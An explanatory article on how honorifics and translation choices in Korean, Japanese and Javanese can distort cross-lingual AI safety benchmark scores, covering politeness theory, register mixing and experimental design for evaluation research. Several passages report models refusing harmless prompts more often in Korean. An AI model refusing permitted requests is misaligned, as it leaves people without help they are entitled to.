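# Translation validity and native-speaker review in cross-lingual AI safety benchmarks, with a focus on honorifics

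## Honorifics and the parts of a cross-lingual safety benchmark

A safety benchmark for a language model is a fixed set of prompts, many of them requests for harmful help, and a rule for scoring the model's answers. A cross-lingual benchmark gives a model the same prompts in several languages and compares the scores. Its designers often write the prompts in English and have them translated, so the comparison depends on each translation making the same request as the original. This is difficult in languages such as Korean, Japanese and Javanese, where ordinary sentences mark respect or social distance through grammar and vocabulary called honorifics. An English sentence usually has no equivalent.

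For example, the verb in the request "Close the door" has at least four ordinary command forms in Korean. The dictionary of the National Institute of Korean Language lists the verb as *닫다* (*datda*, "shut").

| Korean | Romanised | Speech level | Contains *-si-* | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 닫아 | *dada* | *hae* | no | to a close friend, a sibling or someone younger |
| 닫아요 | *dadayo* | *haeyo* | no | casual conversation between adults |
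| 닫으세요 | *dadeuseyo* | *haeyo* | yes | the same, with added respect for the person who is to close the door |
| 닫으십시오 | *dadeusipsio* | *hapsyo* | yes | formal settings, such as an announcement |

The typical uses come mostly from *Speech styles in Korean*, a teaching table from Indiana University. An English speaker could say "Close the door" to a child, a colleague or a stranger, so a translator who receives the sentence alone has to imagine a speaker and a listener before choosing a Korean form. Adding "please" to the English does not determine which form to use. *Korean Grammar*, a learners' guide from learnkorean.in, uses "please" to translate both a *haeyo* command (여기 앉으세요, *yeogi anjeuseyo*, "Please sit here") and a *hapsyo* one (문을 닫으십시오, *muneul dadeusipsio*, "Please close the door").

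### Korean: respect for the listener and respect for the subject

*Hae*, *haeyo* and *hapsyo* are speech levels, the degrees of respect or formality towards the listener that Korean marks in the ending of a sentence. The Korean names avoid confusion, because sources use the English names differently. In a chapter of *Exploring Korean Politeness Across Online and Offline Interactions* (2024), edited by Mary Shin Kim, Hanwool Choe calls the three levels "intimate", "polite" and "deferential". Indiana University calls *hae* "familiar" and uses "intimate" for the level that Choe calls "familiar".

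Choe lists six levels. Two of them, *hao* and *hage*, are falling out of use, so *Building Korean Linguistic Resource for NLU Data Generation* (Yoon, Yoo and colleagues, 2022) reduced the six to four categories for its generator of Korean banking requests. At the sixth level, called plain or *haera*, the door request is 닫아라 (*dadara*). The *hae* and plain commands both lack honorifics, but they are not interchangeable. Mary Shin Kim's *Korean imperatives at two different speech levels* compares them in natural conversation and links the choice between them to the particular interaction.

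Sentence type can be ambiguous in written prompts because the *hae* and *haeyo* levels use one ending for statements, questions, commands and proposals, as Indiana University's table shows. Without the speaker's intonation, a reader has to decide from context whether 닫아요 means "close it", "I am closing it" or "let's close it", whereas 닫으십시오 can only be a command. A translator can also change the sentence type, since Korean customers ask for things with statements ("I want to open an account") and questions ("Can you open an account?") as well as with commands. Yoon and colleagues treat sentence type and speech level as separate settings that a writer can combine.

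The suffix *-si-* honours the subject of the verb, while the speech level expresses respect for the listener. Park (2025) illustrates this in *Korean honorifics* with two sentences. A speaker who tells her mother that Sarah has come says 사라 왔어요 (*Sara wasseoyo*). The *-yo* marks respect for her mother, who is listening, and the verb carries no mark of respect for Sarah. A speaker who tells Sarah that Mother has come says 어머니 오셨어 (*eomeoni osyeosseo*), with *-si-* for the mother and a *hae* ending for Sarah. If the listener and the subject both deserve respect, the speaker can mark both.

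Linguists call the first kind addressee honorifics, because they honour the person spoken to, and the second referent honorifics, because they honour the person spoken about. The two vary independently. *Haeyo* speakers put *-yo* on a remark that it has begun to rain, where the only person to show respect to is the listener. Ceong and Saxon (2020) point out that the sentence stays grammatical and keeps its meaning without the marker, but that leaving it out can give serious offence when the situation calls for it. *Foundations and Evaluations in NLP* (2025) gives the reverse case, a sentence about a grandfather going for a walk, *halabeoji-kkeseo jamsi sanchaegha-si-n-da*, which has *-si-* for the grandfather and the plain ending *-da*. The annotation scheme in *Enhancing Korean Dependency Parsing with Morphosyntactic Features* (2025) accordingly uses different tags for honouring a subject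 and for the formal speech level. Its example of honouring a subject, *seonsaengnimkkeseo osimnida* ("The teacher is coming"), also uses the formal speech level.

In a command such as "Close the door", the subject is the listener, so *-si-* usually honours the listener, as Choe notes for any sentence in which the two are the same person. An experimenter testing how respect affects a model can still vary *-si-* and speech level separately. Replacing 닫아요 with 닫으세요 adds *-si-* without changing the speech level, and replacing 닫으세요 with 닫으십시오 changes the speech level but keeps *-si-*. Comparing 닫아 with 닫으십시오, the obvious "casual against formal" pair, changes both at once, so the experimenter cannot tell which one affected the result.

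A respectful form does not guarantee a respectful effect either. Choe collected text messages between a husband and wife of the same age. Such couples would normally use *hae* with each other, but these two wrote in *haeyo* and *hapsyo*, even for reminders to wear a coat, and explained in interviews that this was their habitual way of showing respect as partners. The chapter also cites work on Korean television dramas in which characters use honorifics sarcastically. A researcher therefore has to check both the form of a prompt and the attitude a reader hears in it.

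### Japanese and Javanese

Japanese honorific speech, *keigo*, has three main kinds. *J-UNIMORPH* (Matsuzaki, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of Japanese verb forms, describes each of them. The polite form (*teineigo*) conveys respect to the listener or reader through endings in *-desu* and *-masu*. "Let's eat pizza" is *piza o tabeyō* between friends and *piza o tabemashō* in the polite form. The respectful form (*sonkeigo*) raises the person whose action the verb describes, so *iku*, "go", becomes *irassharu* when the person going is a customer or a superior. Speakers do not use it for their own actions, which they can describe with the humble form (*kenjōgo*). The humble form lowers the speaker, or the speaker's group, relative to the person who deserves respect, so *iku* becomes *ukagau*.

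The polite form is an addressee honorific, like the Korean speech levels, and the respectful and humble forms are referent honorifics. Japanese referent honorifics cover more than the Korean *-si-*, because the humble form honours someone on the receiving end of an action. *Analyzing Syntactic Generalization Capacity of Pre-trained Language Models on Japanese Honorific Conversion* (Sekizawa and Yanaka, 2023) gives the example *sensei no tokoro ni ukagau*, "I visit the teacher's place", where the verb shows deference to the teacher, not the visitor.

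Choosing the right form can take knowledge that the sentence does not contain. In another of Sekizawa and Yanaka's examples, a boss asks whether any snacks are left, and a junior employee answers *nokori wa itadakimashita*, roughly "had the rest". The humble verb shows deference to whoever supplied the snacks, who could be the boss or another senior person. The Japanese also leaves out the subject, so the answer could mean "I had them" or "we had them". A translator working from English has to know or guess who supplied the snacks.

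Matsuzaki and colleagues list 20 ways to tell someone to eat or not to eat in Japanese, twelve of them commands and eight prohibitions. They range from *tabero*, which they describe as too authoritative for most everyday conversation, to *o-meshiagari kudasai*, which combines a respectful verb with a polite request. Plain and honorific verbs also don't correspond one to one. For example, *ukagau* is the humble counterpart of "come", "go" and "ask", while "go" has three humble counterparts.

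In Javanese the difference lies mostly in the words. *LORAXBENCH* (Aji and Cohn, 2025), a set of language tasks for Indonesia, includes sentences with the same meaning in *ngoko*, the casual register used with friends and peers, and *krama*, the formal register used with parents, bosses and some strangers. "Me" is *aku* in *ngoko* and *kula* in *krama*, and "his soldiers" is *prajurite* in *ngoko* and *prajuritipun* in *krama*. The *krama* data contain 3,621 distinct words and the *ngoko* data 3,756, but only 2,130 occur in both. At the sentence level, Aji and Cohn measured an overlap of 0.11 on the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared words divided by the number of different words in the two sentences together. A translator who moves from *ngoko* to *krama* therefore changes most of the words the model reads. On ordinary tasks such as reading comprehension, models' performance changed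 with the register, and *krama*, which is rare on social media, was among the harder registers.

### From the English source to the score

A benchmark prompt passes through six stages: an English source, a translation, a review, a model's response, a judgement of the response, and a score. The harmless question "How do I open an account at Chase?" can stand in for a safety prompt to illustrate these stages.

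A cross-lingual benchmark starts with prompts in a source language. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), which compares English with Mexican Spanish, started with 363 scenarios written in US English, each in a text-only version and a version with an image, for 726 prompts in all. The researchers then had to choose between direct translation and cultural adaptation. A direct translation changes only the language, so the Korean question would still be about Chase. A cultural adaptation, which some papers call transcreation, also replaces people, institutions and circumstances with local ones, so the question might be about KakaoBank instead.

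*Same Model, Different Weakness* used direct translation because rewriting the content would make an effect of the prompt look like an effect of the language. It preferred human translators because machine translation tends to alter idiom and tone, and because commercial systems may filter harmful text more heavily in some categories than in others. Both reasons are good, but a direct translation leaves the choice of honorific open. A Spanish translator has to choose between *tú* and *usted* for "you", and a Korean translator has to choose a verb ending for the question about Chase.

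Other benchmarks distinguish direct translation from cultural adaptation. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports separate results for translated prompts and for prompts that were then adapted to the local culture. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a test of national-security prompts in English and Korean, varies the language and the geopolitical setting independently, in order to attribute a change in the score to one or the other. But adaptation can also change the honorifics. A translator who knows that the speaker is a customer writing to a Korean bank has a reason to choose a respectful form, which a translator working from the English sentence alone would lack. The adapted prompt may then differ from the direct translation in speech level as well as in setting.

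Review is the third stage. Aji and Cohn had professional translators who were native speakers produce each entry and a second native speaker check it, while software flagged odd lengths and mismatched numbers. This careful procedure also included written guidelines and meetings with the translators. But without an instruction about register, a reviewer who checks only the meaning can approve both 닫아 and 닫으십시오, and can approve a set of prompts that mixes the two. Reviewers still need that instruction when they use automatic aids such as back-translation (translating the text back into English to compare it with the original) and quality estimation (scoring a translation without a human reference), since both Korean forms can be translated back as "Close the door".

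At the fourth stage the model answers, usually after reading more than the user's prompt. The operator of a chatbot supplies a system prompt, a set of standing instructions such as "You are a helpful bank assistant". In a Korean test, the system prompt also has a speech level, and it may tell the model which level to use in reply. The model's answer has a speech level too. Asked to close the door, a household assistant could reply 닫을게요 (*dadeulgeyo*, *haeyo*) or 닫겠습니다 (*datgetseumnida*, *hapsyo*), both meaning "I'll close it". *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026), a test of Korean in-car assistants, uses *hae*, *haeyo* and *hapsyo* in both the drivers' questions and the assistants' answers. It found that current models often fail to keep to the speech level assigned to them.

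Next a judge labels the answer. The judge may be a person, but is often another language model, an AI judge, working from written instructions. This is the last step at which honorifics can affect the result. If the instructions ask whether an answer is "appropriate", a judge may mark down a safe answer for being too familiar. Jeong and colleagues have their judges score speech level and the handling of harmful questions separately. Judges also need the original text. The paper gives English examples for most of its criteria but omits them for honorifics, because the English translations do not reflect the distinctions.

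Instructions that just mention "honorifics" can be too vague for a model to answer or judge reliably. When Sekizawa and Yanaka asked GPT-3, which is much older than current models, to convert sentences to the "proper honorific" form, it mostly added polite endings and left out the respectful and humble verbs they wanted. It scored below 25% on every type of sentence. They suspect their wording was the problem, since polite endings are also honorific in one sense.

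The final stage turns labels into percentages. *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful prompts for African languages, labels each answer as unsafe, a refusal, or a deflection, in which the model misunderstands the prompt or wanders off the subject. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer, and the refusal rate is the share that the model declines. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, so measuring it requires a separate set of prompts. Its rate is the share of those prompts that the model declines. Invented figures for one model in two languages show how the rates can diverge.

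| | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 200 | 200 |
| Unsafe answers (attack success rate) | 30 (15%) | 30 (15%) |
| Refusals (refusal rate) | 160 (80%) | 120 (60%) |
| Deflections (deflection rate) | 10 (5%) | 50 (25%) |
| Harmless requests | 100 | 100 |
| Refusals of harmless requests (over-refusal rate) | 4 (4%) | 15 (15%) |

The model has the same attack success rate in both languages, but the other rows suggest that it is not equally safe in both. In Korean it refuses fewer harmful prompts and more harmless ones. It also gives off-topic responses to a quarter of the harmful prompts, so some of its apparent safety may be a failure to understand. Two real benchmarks each found part of this pattern. In *TukaBench*, moving from English to African languages mainly raised deflection and did not consistently raise attack success. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, models refused more often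 in Korean, including for harmless prompts.

Many published comparisons give only the first rate. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports that, before the paper's safety training, the Llama model had an attack success rate of 30.7% on the prompts translated into Korean and 21.2% on those translated into Japanese. The 9.5-point gap might reflect the model's weaker command of Korean or thinner safety training in it. It could also reflect the endings and verbs the translators chose, which readers would need to check by reading the prompts.

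## Theory: how translation and register can distort a comparison

The Korean and Japanese scores in *How I Aligned Your Model* are comparable only if the two sets of prompts make the same requests in the same manner. Politeness is part of that manner, so the researcher has to decide when a Korean prompt and a Japanese one are equally polite. Linguists have two main accounts of politeness, which lead to different answers.

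### Strategy and discernment

In *Universals in language usage*, Brown and Levinson (1978) based the strategic account on a detailed study of three unrelated languages: Tamil, English and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico. They argued that the same human principles underlie very different polite customs. Their *Politeness* (1987) reissued the work with a survey of the research that followed.

On this account everyone has a public self-image, or "face", with two sides. Negative face is the wish to act without interference, and positive face is the wish for approval. Requests, orders, offers and even thanks can threaten the listener's face, so speakers soften them. Pizziconi (2003), in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, lists the options in order of risk: a speaker can perform the act baldly, soften it to some degree, or avoid it altogether. How much softening an act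 needs depends on its weight, for which Haugh (2005), in *The importance of "place" in Japanese politeness*, gives Brown and Levinson's formula. In words:

weight = power + distance + imposition

Power is the listener's power over the speaker, distance is the social distance between them, and imposition is how serious their culture considers the act. Asking a stranger for money is a greater imposition than asking for the time, so it calls for more softening.

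Sachiko Ide objected in 1989 that this covers only half of politeness. Softening a request is a choice, which she called volition. Japanese speakers also practise discernment (*wakimae*), using the forms that the ranks and roles of the people involved require. In Ide's scheme, as Pizziconi reproduces it, discernment works through formal forms, pronouns, terms of address, speech levels and set phrases, while volition works through strategies such as joking, asking a question or seeking agreement. Hill, Ide and three colleagues (1986) had described discernment as the minimum required of a speaker and volition as the range of permitted changes to it. They thought that discernment underlies politeness in every language, but that it is more prominent than volition in Japanese and less prominent in American English.

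Yoshiko Matsumoto supplied the best-known evidence against the strategic account. A Japanese speaker can say "Today is Saturday" as *kyoo wa doyoobi da*, *kyoo wa doyoobi desu* or *kyoo wa doyoobi degozaimasu*, depending on who is listening. The speaker has to choose a form even though the sentence threatens nobody's face. Usami replied that the formula can account for this choice, since a more powerful listener raises the weight and so calls for a politer form. Haugh answered that the formula measures the weight of threats, and that nobody has explained why a remark about Saturday is a threat.

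Pizziconi accepts that speakers use Japanese honorifics even when nothing threatens anyone's face, but thinks that Ide and Matsumoto concluded too much from this. Japanese speakers soften criticism just as English speakers do, for example by turning "you are too excited" into a question. The safest reading of the dispute seems to be that Japanese has both kinds of politeness, honorifics and softening, and a translator has to deal with both.

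### What "equally polite" can mean

Korean also has both kinds, and they can vary separately. Each of these four requests asks how to open a bank account.

| | *hae* | *haeyo* |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell me how to open an account" | 계좌 만드는 법 알려 줘 (*gyejwa mandeuneun beop allyeo jwo*) | 계좌 만드는 법 알려 줘요 (*... allyeo jwoyo*) |
| "Can you tell me how to open an account?" | 계좌 만드는 법 알려 줄 수 있어? (*... allyeo jul su isseo?*) | 계좌 만드는 법 알려 줄 수 있어요? (*... allyeo jul su isseoyo?*) |

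Moving down the table softens the request, and moving right raises the speech level. The English wording changes only between rows. A translator who renders "Can you tell me how to open an account?" as the *hae* question keeps the softening, but a customer who said it to an unfamiliar bank clerk would probably cause offence.

Brown and Levinson's account implies that two prompts are equally polite if they soften the request by the same amount relative to its weight. Matching the amount of softening alone is not enough, because cultures may rank the same imposition differently. Pizziconi considers Brown and Levinson's relative neglect of this ranking a critical weakness of their model. Ide's account implies that two prompts are equally polite if each uses the form its own language requires for the relationship. By this standard, an English question with no honorifics and a Korean question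 in *haeyo* can be equally polite.

The translator's goal here is usually called pragmatic equivalence. Two prompts are pragmatically equivalent if readers of each would take it to perform the same act, in the same relationship and with the same attitude. On either account of politeness, the experimenter must therefore specify who is speaking to whom. This is awkward for a chatbot prompt, because one user may address the program as they would a shop assistant and another as they would a younger sibling. The experimenter has to stipulate a relationship, and the prompts are then equivalent only for that relationship.

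Neither Korean nor Japanese has a neutral form, because leaving out a respectful form also conveys something. Haugh gives the example of university students who drop the polite suffix *-san* from a close friend's name. Among themselves, this shows that they belong to the same group. If they drop it while talking to the friend's parents, who count as another group, they risk being rude. Verb endings work similarly. Pizziconi (2013), in her *Introduction* to a journal issue on Japanese honorifics, reports that Ide linked plain endings to insiders and polite endings to outsiders. Korean *hae* is the shorter and simpler form in the table above, but a translator can't use it as a default without implying closeness or seniority.

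Counting honorifics isn't a reliable way to compare register across translations either. A Japanese secretary who takes a call from outside the company will often use humble forms when referring to the boss, because the caller is an outsider and the boss belongs to the secretary's own group. Pizziconi notes in the 2013 introduction that standard Japanese generally rules out deferential terms for one's own superiors in this situation, whereas Korean does not. If a benchmark prompt addressed to an outsider mentions "my boss", a correct Korean translation can use forms that raise the boss, while a correct Japanese one uses forms that lower the boss.

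A reviewer who reads only a literal English translation could also mistake a set phrase for an extra demand. *Doozo yoroshiku onegai shimasu* literally means "please treat me favourably", but Japanese speakers use it on meeting someone, roughly as "nice to meet you". Matsumoto treated it as a polite imposition. Pizziconi thinks it is a ritual in which one person casts the other as a benefactor, and hardly a request at all.

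### Four ways a translation can distort the result

Even after the experimenter has specified a relationship, a translation can change the meaning of the request. "How do I shoot a bird at dusk?" could come from a photographer or a hunter. Korean has a separate verb for each meaning, 찍다 (*jjikda*, "take a picture") and 쏘다 (*ssoda*, "fire at"). If the source prompt was about photography and the translator chose 쏘다, the model may refuse more often in Korean because of the mistranslation rather than the language or the level of respect.

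An unintended change in speech level leaves the request intact but alters the relationship it implies between speaker and listener. This can happen when the experimenter asks for *haeyo* and receives *hae*, or doesn't specify a level and receives whichever one the translator prefers. The change is easy to miss when it affects every prompt, because the finished set looks consistent.

Register mixing can occur across a set of prompts or within one. If some prompts in a *haeyo* condition are in *hae*, the condition's score averages over two speech levels. If a single prompt opens in *haeyo* and ends in *hae*, it belongs to neither condition. The model might then respond to the change itself, which a reader could take as careless, abrupt or playful.

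Changing the honorifics in a prompt also changes other things, even when the translator makes no mistake. The command 닫아 ("close it") has two syllables and 닫으십시오 has five. One form may be more frequent in the model's training text, and a very formal ending may sound unnatural in a question about a trivial subject. In Javanese, as Aji and Cohn showed, most of the words change as well. If a model refuses fewer harmful requests in formal Javanese, it may be responding to the respect, or it may have failed to understand the requests because the words were unfamiliar.

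Whether such a change is a confound depends on the researcher's claim. Someone who claims only that users of formal Javanese get less protection can leave the unfamiliar words in, because those users write them. A researcher who claims that models are more compliant when users show respect must rule out the unfamiliar words as the cause.

### Deliberate shifts of speech level

Competent speakers also mix levels. In the introduction to the 2024 volume on Korean politeness, Kim describes Choe's finding that mothers-in-law and daughters-in-law use honorific endings in family chats to save face, show affection or change the role in which they are speaking. Another study in the volume examines adults who use *-yo* and *-supnita* endings when praising, thanking or instructing children, although the age difference would suggest otherwise. The unexpected form draws the child's attention to the behaviour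 that Korean society expects.

*Fluttering Semi-honorifics* (2025) uses interviews, an elicitation experiment and a brief survey to describe an emerging style in which young Koreans alternate between honorific and non-honorific endings when flirting. Speakers most often shift from the polite level (*haeyo*) to the intimate one (*hae*), and they rarely use *-si-*. They alternate over several sentences, typically with someone they are close to but not fully intimate with, and often when a younger man addresses an older woman. The alternation reduces the distance between them while keeping the exchange polite. If a reviewer "corrected" such a message to consistent *haeyo*, it would lose this effect.

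Japanese speakers shift speech level for similar reasons. Haugh shows how a humorous remark at a lower speech level can briefly make two people who have just met feel that they belong to the same group. The 2013 introduction summarises work by Naomi Geyer, who treats discernment as a shared baseline from which speakers depart to convey something. In her data, a speaker who is informal in a formal setting returns to formal speech when acting in an official role. Even in otherwise informal teasing, speakers return to honorifics for a remark aimed directly at a superior.

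These findings weaken Ide's original picture of speakers who, as Hill and colleagues put it, "submit passively to the requirements of the system". They also make prompts harder to review. *Honorifics*, a study of Japanese, treats variable interpretation as normal and asks why typical interpretations exist. A benchmark has to rely on the typical interpretation, because a prompt of one or two sentences gives readers little other context. Mixing speech levels is therefore an error when it conflicts with the level the experimenter assigned, or when the experimenter assigned none and readers can find no reason for the shift. Some mixing does belong in a collection of messages meant to resemble ordinary use.

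### How the share of each level changes a language gap

An invented example shows how much the translators' choices can matter. Suppose that a model refuses 80% of a set of harmful prompts in English. In Korean it refuses 78% of the same prompts when they are in *haeyo* and 66% when they are in *hae*. If *p* is the share of Korean prompts in *haeyo*, the overall Korean refusal rate is

*p* × 78 + (1 − *p*) × 66 = 66 + 12*p*

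Two teams translate the prompts without being told which speech level to use. The first team's set is 90% *haeyo*, which gives a refusal rate of 66 + 10.8 = 76.8%. The second team's set is 30% *haeyo*, which gives 66 + 3.6 = 69.6%.

| Share of prompts in *haeyo* | Korean refusal rate | Gap from English (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78.0% | 2.0 points |
| 90% | 76.8% | 3.2 points |
| 30% | 69.6% | 10.4 points |
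| 0% | 66.0% | 14.0 points |

One team would report a "language gap" of 3.2 points and the other a gap of 10.4, even though both tested the same model on the same requests and every translation could be accurate in meaning. A larger sample wouldn't make the results agree, because the teams are measuring different mixtures of registers.

The appropriate gap depends on the relationship the prompts are meant to reflect. It is the 2-point gap if they should read like messages from one adult to another whom they do not know well, and the 14-point gap if they should read like messages to a close friend. The simplest solution is to report both. A single Korean figure would need weights that reflect how people address chatbots.

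The example assumes that the translators' choice of speech level was unrelated to the content of the requests. Translators might instead use *hae* for crude requests and *haeyo* for technical ones. A researcher who sorted the finished prompts by level would then mistake some of the effect of content for an effect of speech level.

### How wrong-level prompts shrink a difference

The same mixture causes trouble in an experiment that sets out to compare speech levels. Let the true refusal rates be *A* for *haeyo* and *B* for *hae*. In the condition that should be all *haeyo*, a share *m*₁ of the prompts is really in *hae*. In the condition that should be all *hae*, a share *m*₂ is really in *haeyo*. The experimenter observes these rates:

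*haeyo* condition: (1 − *m*₁)*A* + *m*₁*B*

*hae* condition: (1 − *m*₂)*B* + *m*₂*A*

Subtracting the second line from the first and collecting the terms in *A* and *B* gives

observed difference = (1 − *m*₁ − *m*₂) × (*A* − *B*)

If the true rates are 78% for *A* and 66% for *B*, and 15% of the prompts in each condition actually belong to the other, the observed rates are 76.2% and 67.8%. The difference shrinks from 12 points to 8.4. Detecting the smaller difference as reliably takes about twice as many prompts, because the required number grows with the square of 12 ÷ 8.4. If the error shares in the two conditions add up to 100%, the difference disappears, and if they add up to more, it reverses.

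A researcher who knows the error shares can reverse the calculation, dividing 8.4 by 0.7 to recover 12. That works only under several assumptions:

- Every wrong-level prompt is at the other level in the experiment, not at a third level such as *hapsyo*, and no prompt mixes levels internally.
- A *hae* prompt that ended up in the *haeyo* condition by mistake gets the same refusal rate as one written for the *hae* condition.
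- Wrong-level prompts are a random selection of the requests in each condition.

The last assumption is the most doubtful, because translators are likely to make errors on particular kinds of request. Suppose that speech level makes a 24-point difference for half of the requests and none for the rest, so the average is still 12. If all the errors fall in the sensitive half, 30% of the prompts in that half are wrong in each condition. The difference for that half shrinks to 0.4 × 24 = 9.6 points, and the overall difference to 4.8. If all the errors fall in the other half, the overall difference stays at 12 points.

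So far the errors have only hidden an effect or left it unchanged, but a reviewer's attempt to correct them can also create one. Suppose speech level has no effect on a model's refusals. The model refuses 90% of 50 blatant requests and 54% of 50 subtle ones, so its overall rate is 72% in both *haeyo* and *hae*. The translators find it odd to write blatant requests in *hae*, the intimate style, and mistakenly write 20 of them in *haeyo*. A careful reviewer notices and deletes these 20 prompts from the *hae* condition, leaving 30 blatant and 50 subtle requests. The model refuses 54 of these 80, or 67.5%, compared with 72% in the *haeyo* condition. This 4.5-point "honorific effect" comes entirely from the deletion. Deleting the same 20 requests from both conditions would have removed it, and retranslating them correctly would have done so while keeping the full set.

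A wrong ending may also mean the translator was rushing. If the prompts with wrong endings also tend to have vague or mistaken verbs, the two conditions may differ in meaning as well as in level, and the error shares alone are not enough to correct for that.

### Why one wording per condition is not enough

Even if every prompt is at the right speech level, a comparison can still confound level with wording. Suppose an experimenter writes one template for each level and inserts 500 topics into both. The *hae* template ends in 알려 줘 (*allyeo jwo*, "tell me") and the *hapsyo* template in 에 대해 설명해 주십시오 (*-e daehae seolmyeonghae jusipsio*, "please explain about"). If the model refuses more often with one template, the cause could be the speech level or the difference between telling and explaining. Adding topics does not separate these causes, because every topic uses the same two templates.

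The psychologist Herbert Clark described this mistake in 1973 and named it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Experimenters in his field would test many people on a small set of words. Their statistical analyses treated the people as a sample from a larger population but the words as fixed, as if those were the only words of interest. A significant result then showed that other people would probably respond in the same way to those words, but not that other words of the same kind would have the effect, which was what the experimenters usually concluded. In the template experiment, the topics correspond to Clark's people and the two templates to his words.

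The observed difference between two templates at different speech levels is the effect of speech level plus the difference between the effects of their particular wordings. Suppose results for different wordings at the same level have a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between two independently chosen templates then has a standard deviation of about 7 points (5 × √2), even if speech level has no effect and the experimenter uses a million topics.

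In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson used simulations to compare tests that average over the materials, tests that average over the participants, and two tests that allow for variation in both. In extreme cases, each of the averaging tests produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. At that rate, a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time would give them at least half the time when there is no real effect. The tests that allow for both kinds of variation avoided this problem, but they were very conservative when the materials varied little, so they could miss real effects.

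Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, argued that researchers had misunderstood the problem and that Clark's remedy is not always necessary. As Schuurman (2011) summarises their case in a set of seminar slides, the bias depends on experimenters drawing the items in each condition at random and independently. In practice, experimenters often match items across conditions, or rotate them so that each item appears in every condition. Either procedure, done carefully, greatly reduces the bias.

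Korean prompts can sometimes be matched closely. The prompts 계좌 만드는 법 알려 줘 and 계좌 만드는 법 알려 줘요 differ by one syllable, so comparing them isolates the effect of speech level far better than comparing the two unrelated templates did. But this is only one pair, and *-yo* might have a different effect in a question, a longer message or another translator's phrasing. This kind of matching is largely impossible in Javanese.

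### Several translators for every request

A better design has several translators work independently, each writing every request at both speech levels. Statisticians call this a crossed design because it includes every combination of request, translator and level. For example, 50 requests, 8 translators and 2 levels give 800 prompts. A translator who tends to write long or blunt prompts will do so at both levels, so the habit largely cancels out when the experimenter compares the levels.

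Baayen, in *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, recommends analysing such data with a multilevel model, which handles several sources of variation together, in place of separate tests by participant and by item. He also recommends a logistic model for outcomes with two values. A refusal is one, since the model under test either refuses or does not. For this experiment the model could be

log-odds of refusal = baseline + level + request + translator + (request × level) + (translator × level) + (request × translator)

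The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of a refusal divided by the chance of no refusal. "Level" is the average effect of speech level, which the experimenter wants to estimate. "Request" and "translator" account for the model refusing some requests, and some translators' prompts, more often than others. The two terms with "× level" allow the effect of speech level to vary between requests and between translators. The last term covers how a particular translator handled a particular request. Every term that involves a request or a translator is a random effect, meaning that the analysis treats these requests and translators as samples from a larger number that the experimenter could have used, so the result applies beyond the eight people who did the work.

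The benefit shows up in the uncertainty of the estimate. Measured in percentage points for simplicity, the variance of the estimated level effect is approximately

(variation between requests ÷ number of requests) + (variation between translators ÷ number of translators) + (remaining variation ÷ number of pairs)

Here "variation" means the variance of the level effect, and a pair is one translator's two versions of one request. Suppose the standard deviations are 15 points between requests, 6 between translators and 60 for the remainder. The remainder is large because each answer is either a refusal or not. These figures, like the others, are invented. The table compares two experiments with 400 pairs each.

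| | 1 translator, 400 requests | 8 translators, 50 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from requests | 225 ÷ 400 = 0.6 | 225 ÷ 50 = 4.5 |
| Variance from translators | 36 ÷ 1 = 36 | 36 ÷ 8 = 4.5 |
| Remaining variance | 3,600 ÷ 400 = 9 | 3,600 ÷ 400 = 9 |
| Standard error | 6.8 points | 4.2 points |

If the true effect is 12 points, the experiment with eight translators would usually detect it, since 12 is 2.8 times the standard error. With one translator, it is only 1.8 times the standard error. Worse, an experimenter with one translator cannot estimate the variation between translators and would probably leave it out, which is Clark's fallacy. The calculated standard error would then be 3.1 points, and the result would look more certain than the one from eight translators.

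The number of translators need not be exactly eight, but two or three are too few to show much about how translators differ in general. If 800 prompts are too many, the experimenter can divide the requests so that each translator handles only some of them, as long as several people translate each request and everyone writes both levels. The translators should not see one another's work. A translator who writes both versions in one sitting may just swap the endings, which keeps the comparison tightly controlled but may miss other changes a native speaker would naturally make. Writing the versions on different days, with half of the translators starting from *hae*, includes those changes.

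When the aim is to compare languages, the English prompts need the same care as the Korean ones. If each request has one English wording and eight Korean ones, the English score still depends on the habits of whoever wrote the source. Several writers could each write an English version from a description of the situation, and the translators could work from these versions or from the description itself.

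Having every translator write at every speech level does not separate the effect of speech level from other changes that all translators make along with it. If everyone's *hapsyo* prompts are longer than their *hae* prompts, adding more translators will not separate length from level. Baayen stresses the value of including measurements such as length in the model when they are available. An experimenter can add the length of each prompt and the frequency of its words, provided that these also vary within each level. If they hardly vary, the experimenter can ask for some long *hae* prompts and some short *hapsyo* ones, and then check that they still sound natural.

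## Experiments that vary politeness or honorifics within a language

A direct test of honorifics would give a model the same harmful requests at several speech levels and compare how often it refuses. Several politeness experiments have instead measured how well models answer harmless questions, which is easier. An early one, *Should We Respect LLMs?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), compared eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models that are now outdated.

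### Eight levels in three languages

For *Should We Respect LLMs?*, two authors wrote prompts at four basic politeness levels, and two or three native speakers refined the wording. In questionnaires, people then ranked the prompts from least to most polite. This manipulation check tested whether readers noticed the intended differences. The paper reports each prompt's mean rank but not the number of respondents, which makes the precision of the ranks hard to judge. A ranking also doesn't show how much more polite one prompt is than another, since someone who finds two prompts almost equally polite still has to put one above the other.

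On the Japanese knowledge test, GPT-3.5 scored 44.80% with the rudest prompt (level 1) and 51.98% with the next rudest (level 2). GPT-4's scores on the same test stayed between 71.23% and 73.63% across the eight levels. Yin and colleagues concluded that rude prompts often lead to worse answers, that very polite prompts do not reliably lead to better ones, and that the best level of politeness depends on the language.

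The first conclusion has some support, at least for GPT-3.5, but the 7-point drop is weak evidence about the effect of honorifics. The level 1 prompts add an insult and a threat, whereas a Japanese speaker can leave out every polite ending when talking to a friend without insulting or threatening anyone. The prompts at different levels also describe the task in different words and limit the answer in different ways, and these differences alone could affect the score.

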